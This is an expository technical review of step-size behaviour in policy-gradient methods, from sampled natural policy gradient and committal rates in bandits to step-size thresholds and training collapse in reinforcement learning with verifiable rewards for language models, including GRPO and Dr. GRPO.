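With exact rewards, natural policy gradient in a bandit follows its flow exactly and converges exponentially. Sampling changes this completely. The learner now sees only the reward of the arm it draws, so it uses the estimate

r̂(a) = r(a)/π(a) for the arm drawn, and 0 for every other arm.

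Dividing by π(a) makes the average of r̂(a) equal to r(a). It also makes the noise unbounded, because the average of ‖r̂‖² is Σₐ r(a)²/π(a), which goes to infinity as the probability of any arm with a non-zero reward goes to zero.

Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that if all rewards are positive, the update θ ← θ + ηr̂ has a positive probability of converging to any given arm, including a suboptimal one. The theorem assumes noise-free rewards, so this failure comes entirely from which arms the policy happens to draw.

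A bandit with rewards of 1 and 0.5 shows how this happens. The policy starts at equal probabilities with η = 1. If the first draw is the worse arm, its logit rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1 and its probability from 0.5 to 0.73. A second draw raises its logit by 0.5/0.73 = 0.68 and its probability to 0.84. Further draws take it to 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97. The chance that the policy never tries the better arm is the product of these probabilities,

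0.5 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.97 × … ≈ 0.24.

The product doesn't fall to zero because the factors approach 1 so quickly. The natural gradient flow from the same start gives the better arm a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−t/2)), so it always converges to that arm.

A smaller step size makes this failure rare. At η = 0.1, the chance of never sampling the better arm is about 7 in a million. But dividing by small probabilities creates another way to fail. Suppose the policy has learned to pick the better arm 99.5% of the time, a lead of 5.3 in the logits. One draw of the worse arm then raises its logit by 0.1 × 0.5/0.005 = 10, and its probability jumps to 0.99. The chance of at least one such draw after that point is about 5%, and in most of these cases the policy never samples the better arm again. At η = 0.01, the chance of a similar reversal is still about 3%.

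Over a fixed flow time, sampled natural policy gradient steps approach the flow as the step size η goes to zero, because no probability gets close to zero in that time. If training runs indefinitely, though, any positive η leaves some chance of ending at the wrong policy.

### Committal rate

Mei and colleagues explain the failure with a quantity they call the committal rate. Imagine that the learner draws the same arm a at every step. The committal rate κ(a) is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/kᵃ with a = α, where k counts the draws. In symbols,

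κ(a) = sup{α ≥ 0 : k^α (1 − πₖ(a)) stays bounded}.

The probability of drawing arm a at every step is the product of the probabilities πₖ(a), which is positive only if the sum of 1 − πₖ(a) is finite. If 1 − πₖ(a) shrinks like 1/k^α, the sum is finite for α above 1 and infinite for α equal to 1. An algorithm that converges to the best arm with probability 1 must therefore have a committal rate α of at most 1 for every inferior arm.

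Sampled natural gradient has an infinite committal rate, because each draw raises the arm's logit by at least a fixed amount, so 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. In a two-armed bandit, each draw of an arm with reward r increases its logit's lead over the other arm's by 2ηr(1 − π(a)), which shrinks as the arm becomes more probable. After k draws of that arm in a row, 1 − π(a) is about 1/(2ηrk) for large k. The sum of these probabilities over k grows without limit, although only logarithmically, so the policy eventually tries the other arm.

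A low committal rate is not enough by itself. A learner that never updates has a rate of zero and never learns anything.

The same quantity leads to a trade-off between speed and reliability. The theorem covers algorithms that meet two conditions. First, drawing the best arm at every step must make it at least as probable as any other sequence of the same number of draws would. Second, the algorithm must have the same committal rate for the best arm as for at least one inferior arm. Such an algorithm can have at most one of these properties:

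- It converges to the best arm with probability 1.
- It has a positive chance of converging to a deterministic policy faster than order 1/k.

Converging to the best arm faster than 1/k requires a committal rate above 1 for that arm. The second condition implies that some inferior arm then has the same rate, and the learner can get stuck on it. Sampling therefore rules out the exponential convergence of exact natural gradient steps unless one of the conditions is broken.

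A baseline is a reference value that the learner subtracts from each reward, and a well-chosen one breaks the second condition. In the example above, a baseline of 0.75 turns the rewards into +0.25 and −0.25. Drawing the better arm then raises its probability and drawing the worse arm lowers that arm's probability, so every draw improves the policy. Mei and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 for any baseline between the best and second-best rewards, even though the noise remains unbounded. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the learner is trying to find out. Their other remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. If a single run fails 30% of the time, five independent runs all fail only 0.24% of the time.

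Mei and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off explains why PPO and TRPO depend so much on the random seed, since both descend from natural policy gradient. The theorem does not establish this. PPO doesn't divide rewards by the current probability of the action, and its first gradient step on each batch follows the ordinary policy gradient.

### Convergence at any constant step size

Ordinary softmax policy gradient just satisfies the committal-rate condition. *Small steps no more* proves that, with bounded rewards and no ties between arms, it finds the best arm with probability 1 at every constant step size. Smoothness arguments do not work for large η because expected reward may not rise from step to step, even on average. The proof instead counts how often the learner draws each arm.

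With probability 1, the learner draws an arm infinitely often exactly when the arm's probabilities over all steps add up to infinity. If the learner draws an arm only finitely often, this sum is therefore finite. Each time the learner draws a different arm, the first arm's logit changes by at most η times its probability times the largest reward, so the total of these changes is finite and the logit stays bounded.

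The learner draws at least two arms infinitely often. Suppose instead that it draws only one arm, a, infinitely often. The logits of the other arms stay bounded. The logit of a changes in proportion to 1 − π(a), which is the sum of the other arms' probabilities, so its changes also have a finite total. Every logit is then bounded, so every probability stays above some positive number and the learner must draw every arm infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

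The best arm must be among them. If the learner drew it only finitely often, its logit would be bounded from below. The worst of the arms that the learner keeps drawing would have a logit bounded from above, because the expected reward eventually stays above that arm's reward and its logit tends to fall. The ratio of that arm's probability to the best arm's would then stay bounded, which is impossible if the learner draws that arm infinitely often and the best arm only finitely often. The proof then removes the inferior arms one at a time, starting with the worst. For each, the accumulated drift outgrows the accumulated noise and sends the arm's probability to zero relative to the best arm's.

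This theorem shows that the flow's result carries over in the last of the three senses, meaning that the sampled steps end at the same policy as the flow. It does not limit how many steps they take. With η = 100 and equal starting probabilities, half of all runs on the bandit with rewards of 1 and 0.5 draw the worse arm first. That draw gives the worse arm a lead of 50 in the logits and leaves the better arm with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². The lead keeps growing with each repeated draw of the worse arm. By the formula for repeated draws, these runs take a median of about 7 × 10⁴⁹ steps to first try the better arm.

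The paper's simulations show a milder version of the same problem. They use four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten runs of a million steps for each step size.

| Step size | Runs still far from the best reward after a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

The runs that found the best arm ended closer to the optimum at larger step sizes, with shortfalls of around e⁻¹⁴ at η = 1 and e⁻²⁰⁰ at η = 1,000. The step-size threshold in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* would be about 0.00007 here, so the condition in that proof is far stricter than necessary for these runs.

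*Small steps no more* also proves that after some finite time τ, the average shortfall over n steps decreases like (log n)/n. But τ is random and has no stated bound, and in the stuck runs it exceeds the length of the experiment. The proof covers only bandits with a separate logit for each arm, so it does not apply to neural policies or problems with several states.

### The diffusion approximation

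Unlike gradient flow, a diffusion approximation removes only the overshooting and keeps the noise. It replaces the steps with a continuous random path that has the same average motion and the same variance. In flow time, it is

dθ = ∇J dt + √(η/B) · S dW.

Here B is the batch size, the number of samples averaged in each gradient estimate. SSᵀ is the covariance of the gradient from one sample, and W is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over an interval of length t has variance t. The factor √η comes from how noise accumulates over a fixed flow time, as described in the first section. Averaging B samples divides the noise by √B.

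The noise therefore depends on η/B, so doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves the diffusion unchanged. Raising B alone brings training closer to gradient flow. The table below gives the typical long-run distance from the maximum for the quadratic example with λ = σ = 1.

| Step size | Batch size | Finite steps | Diffusion | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.224 | 0 |
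| 0.1 | 16 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 4.36 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 256 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0 |

At η = 0.1 the diffusion is accurate for every batch size, while the flow is accurate only for large batches. At η = 1.9, close to the stability limit of 2, the diffusion underestimates the distance by a factor of about 4.5. Larger batches don't reduce this factor, because it comes from overshooting.

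Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, applies this approximation to softmax policy gradient with one sample per step. He believes the approximation is good but does not prove it. He measures performance by regret, the total reward lost over n rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. If the learner's shortfall at step k decreases like 1/k, as it does under exact softmax gradients, regret grows only like log n. A learner that gets stuck on an inferior arm has regret proportional to n.

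### Step sizes for low regret

For two arms whose rewards have a variance of 1, the critical step size in the diffusion is the reward gap Δ. Let p be the better arm's probability. Its log-odds drift upward at the rate 2ηΔp(1 − p) per round, whatever the step size. The worse arm's odds, (1 − p)/p, change on average at the rate

2η(η − Δ)(1 − p)².

The average odds of the worse arm fall only if the step size η is below Δ. At larger step sizes, typical runs still improve, but the average odds rise because in a few runs the policy puts almost all its probability on the worse arm. Expected regret is also an average over runs, so a few failed runs can account for most of it.

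Below the threshold, with Δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and a million rounds, Lattimore's bound on expected regret is 116, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse arm. He credits the idea behind the proof to Baudry and colleagues, whose 2025 paper *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?* analysed the sampled updates themselves. They found that a step size above the gap can prevent logarithmic regret.

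In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove that the same diffusion, with any number of arms and no ties, converges to the best arm with probability 1 at every constant step size. Their logarithmic regret bound holds only when the step size is below a threshold, and they attribute the difference to rare paths.

#### More than two arms

With more arms, the log-odds of the best arm against another arm a drift at the rate

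η[π(a)Δₐ + (π(1) − π(a))D],

where arm 1 is the best, Δₐ is the gap between it and arm a, and D is the current shortfall in expected reward. Under the flow from an even start, π(1) never falls below π(a), so the drift is always positive. Noise can put arm a ahead. The second term is then negative, and if the shortfall is large it can outweigh the first, so the policy moves further towards arm a.

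To keep this from happening, Lattimore requires

η ≤ Δ²/(8 log(2n²)),

with Δ the gap between the best arm and the second best. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the limit is 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, over two thousand times smaller than the two-armed threshold. The regret is then at most of order K log K · log n/η for K arms. Since η itself has to shrink like 1/log n, the bound grows like the square of log n.

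The dependence on Δ² reflects how the algorithm behaves, not just a weakness of the proof. Lattimore constructs a bandit with two good arms separated by a small gap Δ and many arms that are worse by 1. While the probability of choosing a bad arm falls, the logits of both good arms rise quickly, and any small difference between them grows. In his informal analysis, the best arm's lead over the second best is roughly normally distributed. The mean and standard deviation of this lead both grow exponentially at first, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation approaches 2Δ/√η. The wrong arm therefore leads in about 2% of runs at η = Δ², where the ratio is 2, and in 42% at η = 100Δ², where the ratio is 0.2.

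By the time the bad arms have almost no probability, one of the two good arms has nearly all of it. This leaves a two-armed problem, often with a very bad starting point. Lattimore proves that regret is proportional to n over a long horizon if η is above a constant times Δ² and the number of arms is at least of order log(n/Δ). Gradient flow from the same uniform starting policy always favours the best arm, however small Δ is.

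Jia and Ouyang's threshold appears to conflict with this result. If all rewards have a variance of 1, they require only

η < 2Δ/K,

which is proportional to Δ and does not depend on the number of rounds. The explanation lies in the constant. Their regret bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of arms. For ten arms with gaps between 0.1 and 1 and η = 0.01, this term is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Regret cannot exceed 1 per round in this case, so the bound says nothing about runs shorter than 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. Lattimore's construction also limits the horizon to a length exponential in the number of arms, so both theorems can hold: regret can grow linearly for a very long time before it becomes logarithmic.

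#### From the diffusion back to finite steps

Lattimore later carried his upper bound over to sampled steps. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and requires

η ≤ Δ²/(120 Δ_max log(nK)),

where Δ_max is the largest gap. The regret bound has the same form as in the diffusion. The proof follows the same steps, with a Taylor expansion in place of stochastic calculus, and it also allows several arms to tie for best. For these small step sizes, then, the conclusion drawn from the continuous model does hold for the algorithm. Lattimore calls the condition on η disappointing. He suggests that the learner could safely raise η once the best arm has pulled ahead, but it has no direct way to observe when that happens.

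The same paper reports that Baudry and colleagues found an error in the proof of logarithmic regret in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. Lattimore expects the corrected argument to give a regret bound that is a power of log n instead.

Jia and Ouyang also prove a version for sampled steps in which the learner may subtract a baseline from each reward. It holds when the step size η is at most Δ/(KΓ), where Γ bounds the average squared difference between reward and baseline, with extra weight on large differences. A baseline close to the typical reward lowers Γ, which permits larger steps.

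### Overcommitment in larger problems

Bandit theory predicts that overly large steps make a policy nearly deterministic before it has explored enough. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, looked for this effect in problems with many states. Their main test was a two-dimensional world where the nearer of two goals gave a reward of 1, the farther one gave 10, and every move subtracted 0.01. They trained policies with 800 randomly chosen step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴, using REINFORCE with 50 episodes per update. Each run had up to 2,000 updates to reach a near-optimal policy.

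Learning was slower but usually succeeded with step sizes below the best one, while above it training times rose sharply and many runs never found a good policy. Jordan and colleagues call this the "cliff of overcommitment". The best step size lay at the edge of the cliff or slightly beyond it, so a value tuned on one problem can easily be too large for another.

Larger steps made each policy's entropy fall faster, and the failed runs had low entropy and a reward that had stopped changing. Overshooting, with sudden drops in reward, occurred in successful runs too, and policies that remained random enough could recover. This matches the bandit results, in which the lasting damage from a large step is the loss of exploration.

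It also means that a guarantee of improvement at every step offers little protection. Jordan and colleagues note that a policy improves if it commits fully to any action better than its current average, but it then stops exploring. Such a step would satisfy both the ascent lemma and a line search that checks for higher reward.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of large steps. An exact gradient step of size 100 caused the same kind of overcommitment in the three-armed bandit discussed earlier. Repeating some runs with much larger batches would help separate them, since batch size changes the noise but not the average step.

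PPO also had a cliff. With neural networks, its final entropy fell as the step size increased, then rose, then dropped suddenly at the cliff. Jordan and colleagues do not explain this pattern. They also trained PPO to control a simulated four-legged robot, with 20 runs of 100 million time steps for each step size. Above the best step size, the policy's actions became less varied and its reward fell. At the highest step sizes, the actions became more varied again while reward kept falling, which probably indicates divergence.

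Some neural-network policies failed even with small steps, most often when the actions were continuous, so overcommitment does not explain every failure. Jordan and colleagues speculate that the networks lost the ability to change their behaviour, or that a policy with a single preferred direction of movement could not explore both goals. Small steps make both sampling noise and discretisation error small over a given flow time, so these failures could come from the gradient flow itself. At the very smallest step sizes, a simpler explanation is that the policy has hardly moved, since 2,000 plain gradient steps of size 10⁻⁸ cover a flow time of only 0.00002.

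## Step-size thresholds for fine-tuning on verifiable rewards

Jordan and colleagues found their cliff by experiment, in small simulated environments. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) derive a step-size threshold for language models from theory, and claim that training converges below it and collapses above it. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected reward J is the probability of a correct response.

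### The Gradient Gap

Every possible response to a given prompt is either correct or wrong. Let g⁺ be the average of ∇log π_θ over the correct responses, weighted by how often the policy produces each one, and let g⁻ be the same average over the wrong responses. Suk and Duan call the difference g⁺ − g⁻ the Gradient Gap.

The Gradient Gap points in the same direction as the policy gradient. Since J is the total probability of the correct responses, the identity ∇p = p ∇log p gives

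∇J = J g⁺.

The wrong responses have total probability 1 − J, so in the same way

−∇J = (1 − J) g⁻.

Solving for g⁺ and g⁻ and subtracting gives g⁺ − g⁻ = ∇J/J + ∇J/(1 − J), or

∇J = J(1 − J)(g⁺ − g⁻).

The derivative of log(J/(1 − J)) with respect to J is 1/(J(1 − J)), so the Gradient Gap is also the gradient of the log-odds of success. Under gradient flow, the log-odds change at the rate

J(1 − J) ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²,

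which is never negative.

Unlike the policy gradient, the Gradient Gap need not shrink as the policy improves. For a prompt with one correct and one wrong response, each with its own logit, the Gradient Gap is (1, −1) at every value of J. Its length stays at √2, while the length of ∇J falls to zero as J approaches 1.

### The effect of a finite step

Suk and Duan write each update as

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηwₖ,

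where the direction wₖ has length at most 1. Their η therefore limits how far the parameters move. It differs from the learning rate, which they call α and which multiplies the gradient. For an exact policy-gradient step, η = α‖∇J‖.

The alignment Δμ = w · (g⁺ − g⁻) measures how fast the log-odds rise at the start of the step. If each response has a logit that is linear in the parameters, the whole step changes the log-odds by

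ηΔμ + (η²/2)(Var⁺ − Var⁻) + terms of order η³.

Here Var⁺ is the variance of w · ∇log π_θ among correct responses and Var⁻ is its variance among wrong ones. (Suk and Duan omit the factor of ½. Logits that curve add another term of order η².)

The odds of success are the total weight of the correct responses divided by the total weight of the wrong ones, where a response's weight is the exponential of its logit. Suppose two wrong responses are equally likely, and a step raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The average logit stays the same, but their total weight grows by 54%, because raising one logit adds more weight than lowering the other removes. If the logits change by only 0.1, it grows by 0.5%. A step that affects wrong responses unevenly therefore lowers the odds of success, and this loss grows with the square of the step length.

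Uneven effects on correct responses raise the odds in the same way. Suk and Duan expect the loss to dominate in language models because a model can be wrong in many ways but is usually right in only a few consistent ways. This is plausible, but they measure neither variance.

### The convergence condition

The convergence theorem assumes that ∇log π_θ has length at most G for every response, and that L bounds how fast it changes as the parameters move. For η up to 1/(2√L), the change in the log-odds then differs from ηΔμ by at most (L + 8G²)η². If also

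η ≤ Δμ / (2(L + 8G²)),

this error is at most half of ηΔμ, so each step raises the log-odds by at least ηΔμ/2. The argument is the ascent lemma from the second section, applied to the log-odds instead of the reward. If Δμ never falls below some positive value, a constant η within the limit makes 1 − J shrink exponentially. If the sums of ηΔμ and η² both stay finite, J stays below 1 however long training lasts.

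With G = 1, L negligible and Δμ = 0.005, the condition allows steps of length up to about 0.0003. At that length, the guaranteed progress is so slow that raising the log-odds by one unit, for instance from a success rate of 50% to 73%, could take 1.3 million steps.

### The collapse theorem

Suk and Duan also prove that longer steps can make learning fail completely. In the problem they construct, Δμ is positive at every step, yet J falls at every step and tends to zero. The theorem covers any constant η in the range

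60Δμ/(L + G²) ≤ η ≤ 1/(2√(L + G²)).

With the same numbers as before, this is the range from 0.3 to 0.5. The upper end only marks where the proof stops applying.

Between 0.0003 and 0.3, neither theorem determines what happens. Suk and Duan call the threshold sharp because both limits are proportional to Δμ/(L + G²) when L is at most of order G². But the constants differ by a factor of about a thousand, so the theorems do not identify a single value that separates convergence from collapse. The collapse theorem also covers only one constructed problem, whereas the convergence theorem covers every problem that meets its assumptions.

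That problem has one correct response, two wrong ones and two parameters, x and y. The correct response has logit Gy/2, and the wrong responses have logits Gx/2 and −Gx/2. Raising y makes the correct response more likely. For a fixed y, moving x away from zero makes one wrong response more likely than the other and increases their combined probability.

Training starts at x = −η/3 and y = 0. Each update makes x jump between −η/3 and η/3 and lowers y slightly. Δμ is positive because x moves towards zero at the start of a jump, which reduces the weight of the wrong responses by more than the fall in y hurts the correct one. But the full jump carries x past zero to the mirror-image position, where the wrong responses have the same total weight as before, so the only net effect is the small fall in y.

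With G = 1 and η = 0.4, the first-order term predicts that each step raises the log-odds by 0.0071. The variance term lowers them by 0.0089, for a net loss of 0.0018. Ten thousand steps reduce the probability of success from about one third to about 10⁻⁸.

These updates follow a constructed direction about 87° away from the true policy gradient, which points almost entirely towards higher y. A step of the same length along the true gradient would raise the log-odds by about 0.13. In this problem, a true-gradient step of any length raises J, because it always raises the correct response's logit by more than the logit of either wrong response. The theorem therefore shows that positive alignment is not enough to prevent collapse, but not that exact policy gradient collapses.

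For logits that are linear in the parameters, a tighter calculation closes the gap between the two theorems. If the bound G holds at all parameter values, a step of length η cannot change two responses' logits by amounts that differ by more than Gη. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, then limits the loss from uneven effects to G²η²/8. The log-odds therefore rise at every step as long as

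η < 8Δμ/G²,

which is 0.04 in the numerical example. If the sideways jumps in the constructed problem have a length of almost η instead of 2η/3, the same collapse can occur at values of η just above this limit. For these policies, the worst-case threshold over all directions with a given alignment really is sharp. Neural networks have logits that are not linear in the parameters, so this calculation does not cover them.

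### Why exact tabular steps do not collapse

Tabular softmax policy gradient with exact gradients converges at every constant learning rate, so it has no collapse threshold. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct response has a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage. A step of any length then raises all the correct logits and lowers all the wrong ones, which increases the log-odds of a correct response. The constructed problem differs because its two wrong responses share the parameter x, and any change in x that lowers one of their logits raises the other.

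Fixing the step length does not cause the collapse either. An ordinary gradient step gets shorter as J approaches 1, so keeping its length at η means using a learning rate of η/‖∇J‖, which grows without limit. With one correct and one wrong response, each step of length η along the gradient raises the log-odds by √2·η. The shortfall 1 − J then shrinks exponentially, whereas with a constant learning rate α it is about 1/(2αk) after k steps.

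The convergence proof by Liu and colleagues covers any sequence of learning rates that stays above some positive constant, including steps of fixed length. Mei and colleagues also list a normalised form of policy gradient among the methods that reach the best policy when gradients are exact.

Fixed-length steps do cause problems when the best value of a parameter is finite. In the two-question example from the first section, they generally jump back and forth across the optimum, θ = 0.2, without settling there. The same happens to the parameter x in the constructed problem, because its best value is zero.

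For exact gradients, the convergence condition reduces to an ordinary limit on the learning rate. The direction w is then parallel to the Gradient Gap, so Δμ = ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖ and η = αJ(1 − J)Δμ. Substituting this into the condition cancels Δμ and leaves

αJ(1 − J) ≤ 1/(2(L + 8G²)).

Since J(1 − J) is at most ¼, any learning rate up to 2/(L + 8G²) satisfies the condition throughout training. For the two-armed bandit, this limit is about 0.12 and the smoothness bound gives 0.8, although in reality there is no limit.

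Adapting the step size to Δμ therefore matters mainly when updates deviate from the true gradient. They can deviate because of sampling noise, an optimiser that rescales the gradient, or prompts that pull shared parameters in different directions. But some policies are still unsafe with exact gradients, as the two-question example showed.

### Response length and success rate

A language model generates a response token by token, so ∇log π_θ for the whole response is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If each token's gradient has norm at most Gₚ, the sum over T tokens can have norm as large as TGₚ. The term 8G² in the convergence condition would then grow like T².

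Suk and Duan reduce this to T. Each token's contribution has mean zero under the policy, given the text before it, so contributions from different tokens partly cancel and the typical squared size of their sum grows like T.

This cancellation applies to the average over all responses, but the loss in the log-odds depends on the wrong responses alone. These make up a fraction 1 − J of the total, so their mean square can be up to 1/(1 − J) times the overall one. If contributions change slowly with the parameters, the main condition becomes

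η ≤ Δμ(1 − J) / (2Gₚ²T),

where T is now the typical response length. The full theorem adds terms for the smoothness of the policy and the maximum length. It also replaces T/(1 − J) with eight times the square of the maximum length once that is smaller, so the limit does not fall to zero as J approaches 1.

For a given alignment, doubling the response length halves the permitted step size, and raising the success rate from 50% to 99% divides it by 50.

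A second collapse theorem uses almost the same construction, with a correct response that repeats one token T times. For T = 1,000, Gₚ = 1, Δμ = 0.005 and negligible smoothness terms, it applies to step sizes from 0.0006 to 0.016. The lower end of this range is proportional to 1/T, which supports the dependence on length. The example does not test the dependence on 1 − J, because J falls throughout and 1 − J is never small.

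### Effective step sizes of GRPO and Dr. GRPO

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for one prompt is √(J(1 − J)), and divides each response's contribution by its length. Dr. GRPO is a variant that omits both divisions. Ignoring clipping, repeated updates on the same data and sampling noise, Suk and Duan find that the step lengths for one prompt scale as

GRPO: η ≈ αΔμ√(J(1 − J))/T

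Dr. GRPO: η ≈ αΔμJ(1 − J).

The permitted step scales as Δμ(1 − J)/T. Both methods therefore scale the step correctly with Δμ, but only GRPO also scales it correctly with response length. Suk and Duan suggest that this explains why length normalisation stabilises training. If responses become longer during training, a learning rate that was safe for Dr. GRPO at the start could become too large later.

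As the success rate rises, the ratio of the actual step to the permitted step also changes differently for the two methods. The following table gives this ratio in arbitrary units at a fixed response length.

| Success rate J | GRPO, √(J/(1 − J)) | Dr. GRPO, J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.999 |

With a fixed learning rate, GRPO's steps eventually exceed the simplified limit. If the learning rate is a tenth of the largest value allowed at J = 0.5, the steps exceed the limit once the success rate reaches about 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may explain why the success rate in GRPO training levels off below 100%.

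The explanation is presented as a hypothesis, and the theorem does not prove it. Keeping the step size within the threshold is sufficient for progress, but exceeding it does not imply a stall. With one correct and one wrong response, each with its own logit, exact GRPO steps without the length division still make J converge to 1. After k steps, the shortfall 1 − J is about 1/(αk)², smaller than it would be without dividing by the standard deviation.

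Sampling offers a simpler explanation for slow progress at high success rates. If every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With four responses per prompt and a success rate of J = 0.99, this happens in 96% of groups.

Suk and Duan extend the convergence theorem to many prompts by treating the prompt as the first part of the response. The alignment averaged over all prompts then replaces the single-prompt alignment in the theorem. GRPO fits this version less well because it divides by a different standard deviation for each prompt, which changes the direction of the combined update. The scaling rules still hold approximately if success rates are similar across prompts, for example when developers filter out prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

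### Suk and Duan's experiments

The main simulation is a contextual bandit, in which the correct arm depends on a context that plays the role of a prompt. There are 100 arms, and each context is a list of ten numbers. A hidden linear rule scores the arms for each context, and the highest-scoring arm is correct. At each iteration, the learner takes an exact gradient step of size 0.1 for one context, chosen from those with success rates between 20% and 80%. Because the policy shares its parameters across contexts, each update changes its behaviour in all of them.

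Suk and Duan tracked 500 other contexts and added up the positive values of ηΔμ for each. Success rose with this total along an S-shaped curve, as the log-odds formula predicts. Success improved quickly in some contexts, but in others it stayed flat or collapsed towards zero. It improved faster in contexts whose alignment was close to that of the training contexts.

They attribute the failures to overshooting, but the experiment cannot separate overshooting from updates that point in the wrong direction. The total counts only positive alignment, so a context whose alignment is usually negative would have a nearly flat total and a falling success rate at any step size. Repeating the simulation with smaller steps over the same flow time would distinguish the two, since only overshooting would disappear.

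The language-model experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters specialised in mathematics, with one run on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Problems | Learning rate | Steps | Maximum response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 256 tokens |
| DAPO-17k | Competition problems | 10⁻⁶ | 1,051 | 2,048 tokens |
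| DeepScaleR | Competition problems | 10⁻⁶ | 733 | 2,048 tokens |

Each step used four prompts with four responses each. Suk and Duan held out 20% of the questions to measure accuracy and estimated the alignment from the GRPO gradient using the scaling formula above. On all three datasets, accuracy rose with cumulative alignment roughly as predicted.

None of these runs varied the learning rate on a fixed dataset, so they do not test the prediction that training collapses above a threshold. Plotting accuracy against cumulative alignment cannot locate the threshold, because in the constructed collapse problem cumulative alignment grows without limit even though the probability of success goes to zero. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same data at several learning rates and check whether the collapse point changes with alignment, response length and success rate as predicted.

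### Learning-rate sweeps in language-model training

Other groups have varied the learning rate, but not to test this theory. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, which has harder problems, and Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger dataset. Each run used a basic policy-gradient method and a constant learning rate.

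Final reward was highest at an intermediate learning rate and lower on both sides. LoRA reached the same peak as full fine-tuning and performed well over a wider range of learning rates. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

Such a peak in final reward does not establish a collapse threshold. At low learning rates, training may not have progressed far enough by the end of the run. At high rates, final reward alone is not enough to tell a sudden collapse from overcommitment or persistent noise.

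The tenfold difference shows that no single learning rate can mark the boundary for a given model and task. The constants G and L depend on which parameters the developer trains and how they affect the output. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives another example. In its RLVR sweeps, the best learning rate fell as the rank of the LoRA matrices rose and the factor multiplying them stayed constant. The expected relationship was one over the square root of the rank.

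The appropriate learning rate also depends on the optimiser. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared plain gradient steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in RLVR. The two gave similar results. On Qwen3-8B with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the average score over six benchmarks was 70.0 with plain steps and 69.5 with AdamW. But plain steps needed a much larger learning rate, so a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with AdamW cannot be compared directly with α in Suk and Duan's formulas. Plain steps would offer a cleaner test of the theory, since their length is the learning rate times the length of the estimated gradient.

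Several reports describe stable settings or individual collapses. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) swept the learning rate for GRPO with 256 responses per batch or prompt set and chose 5 × 10⁻⁶ as the best compromise between stability and performance. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* describes learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ or less and thousands of responses per update as typical conservative choices. In its experiments, GRPO collapsed with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

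Changing both settings at once increases the step size and the sampling noise together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Under the same aggressive settings, training stayed stable when the researchers excluded the tokens, typically fewer than 8%, that their curvature estimate linked to sudden changes in the objective or the policy. The stability of a given learning rate therefore depends on the direction of the updates as well as their length, which is consistent with Suk and Duan's analysis.

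*Structure Over Scale* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison because it changed only the learning-rate schedule. When an adapter for Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on MATH at a constant rate and a batch size of 64, reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. Gradually lowering the rate to 15% of its maximum avoided the collapse. This fits the prediction that the safe step shrinks as success rises, but it also fits the paper's explanation that large late updates are harmful because the advantage estimates become unstable.

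A low learning rate does not always prevent collapse. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to check mathematical proofs, reports occasional collapses at a learning rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁷, even with a declining schedule, tight clipping and a penalty on departures from a reference model. Accuracy fell suddenly and response length changed sharply. Just before a collapse became obvious, the model's reasoning often looked odd, though its verdicts could still be correct.

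*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes collapse in models that use search tools over several turns to a different mechanism, lazy likelihood displacement, in which training barely raises, or even lowers, the probability of correct responses. Reward often deteriorates before the final collapse, which the paper takes as evidence against a purely random failure. Because collapse may have this other cause, a sudden drop in reward is not enough to show that a run crossed Suk and Duan's threshold. Showing that would require measuring the alignment and the variance among wrong responses before the drop.

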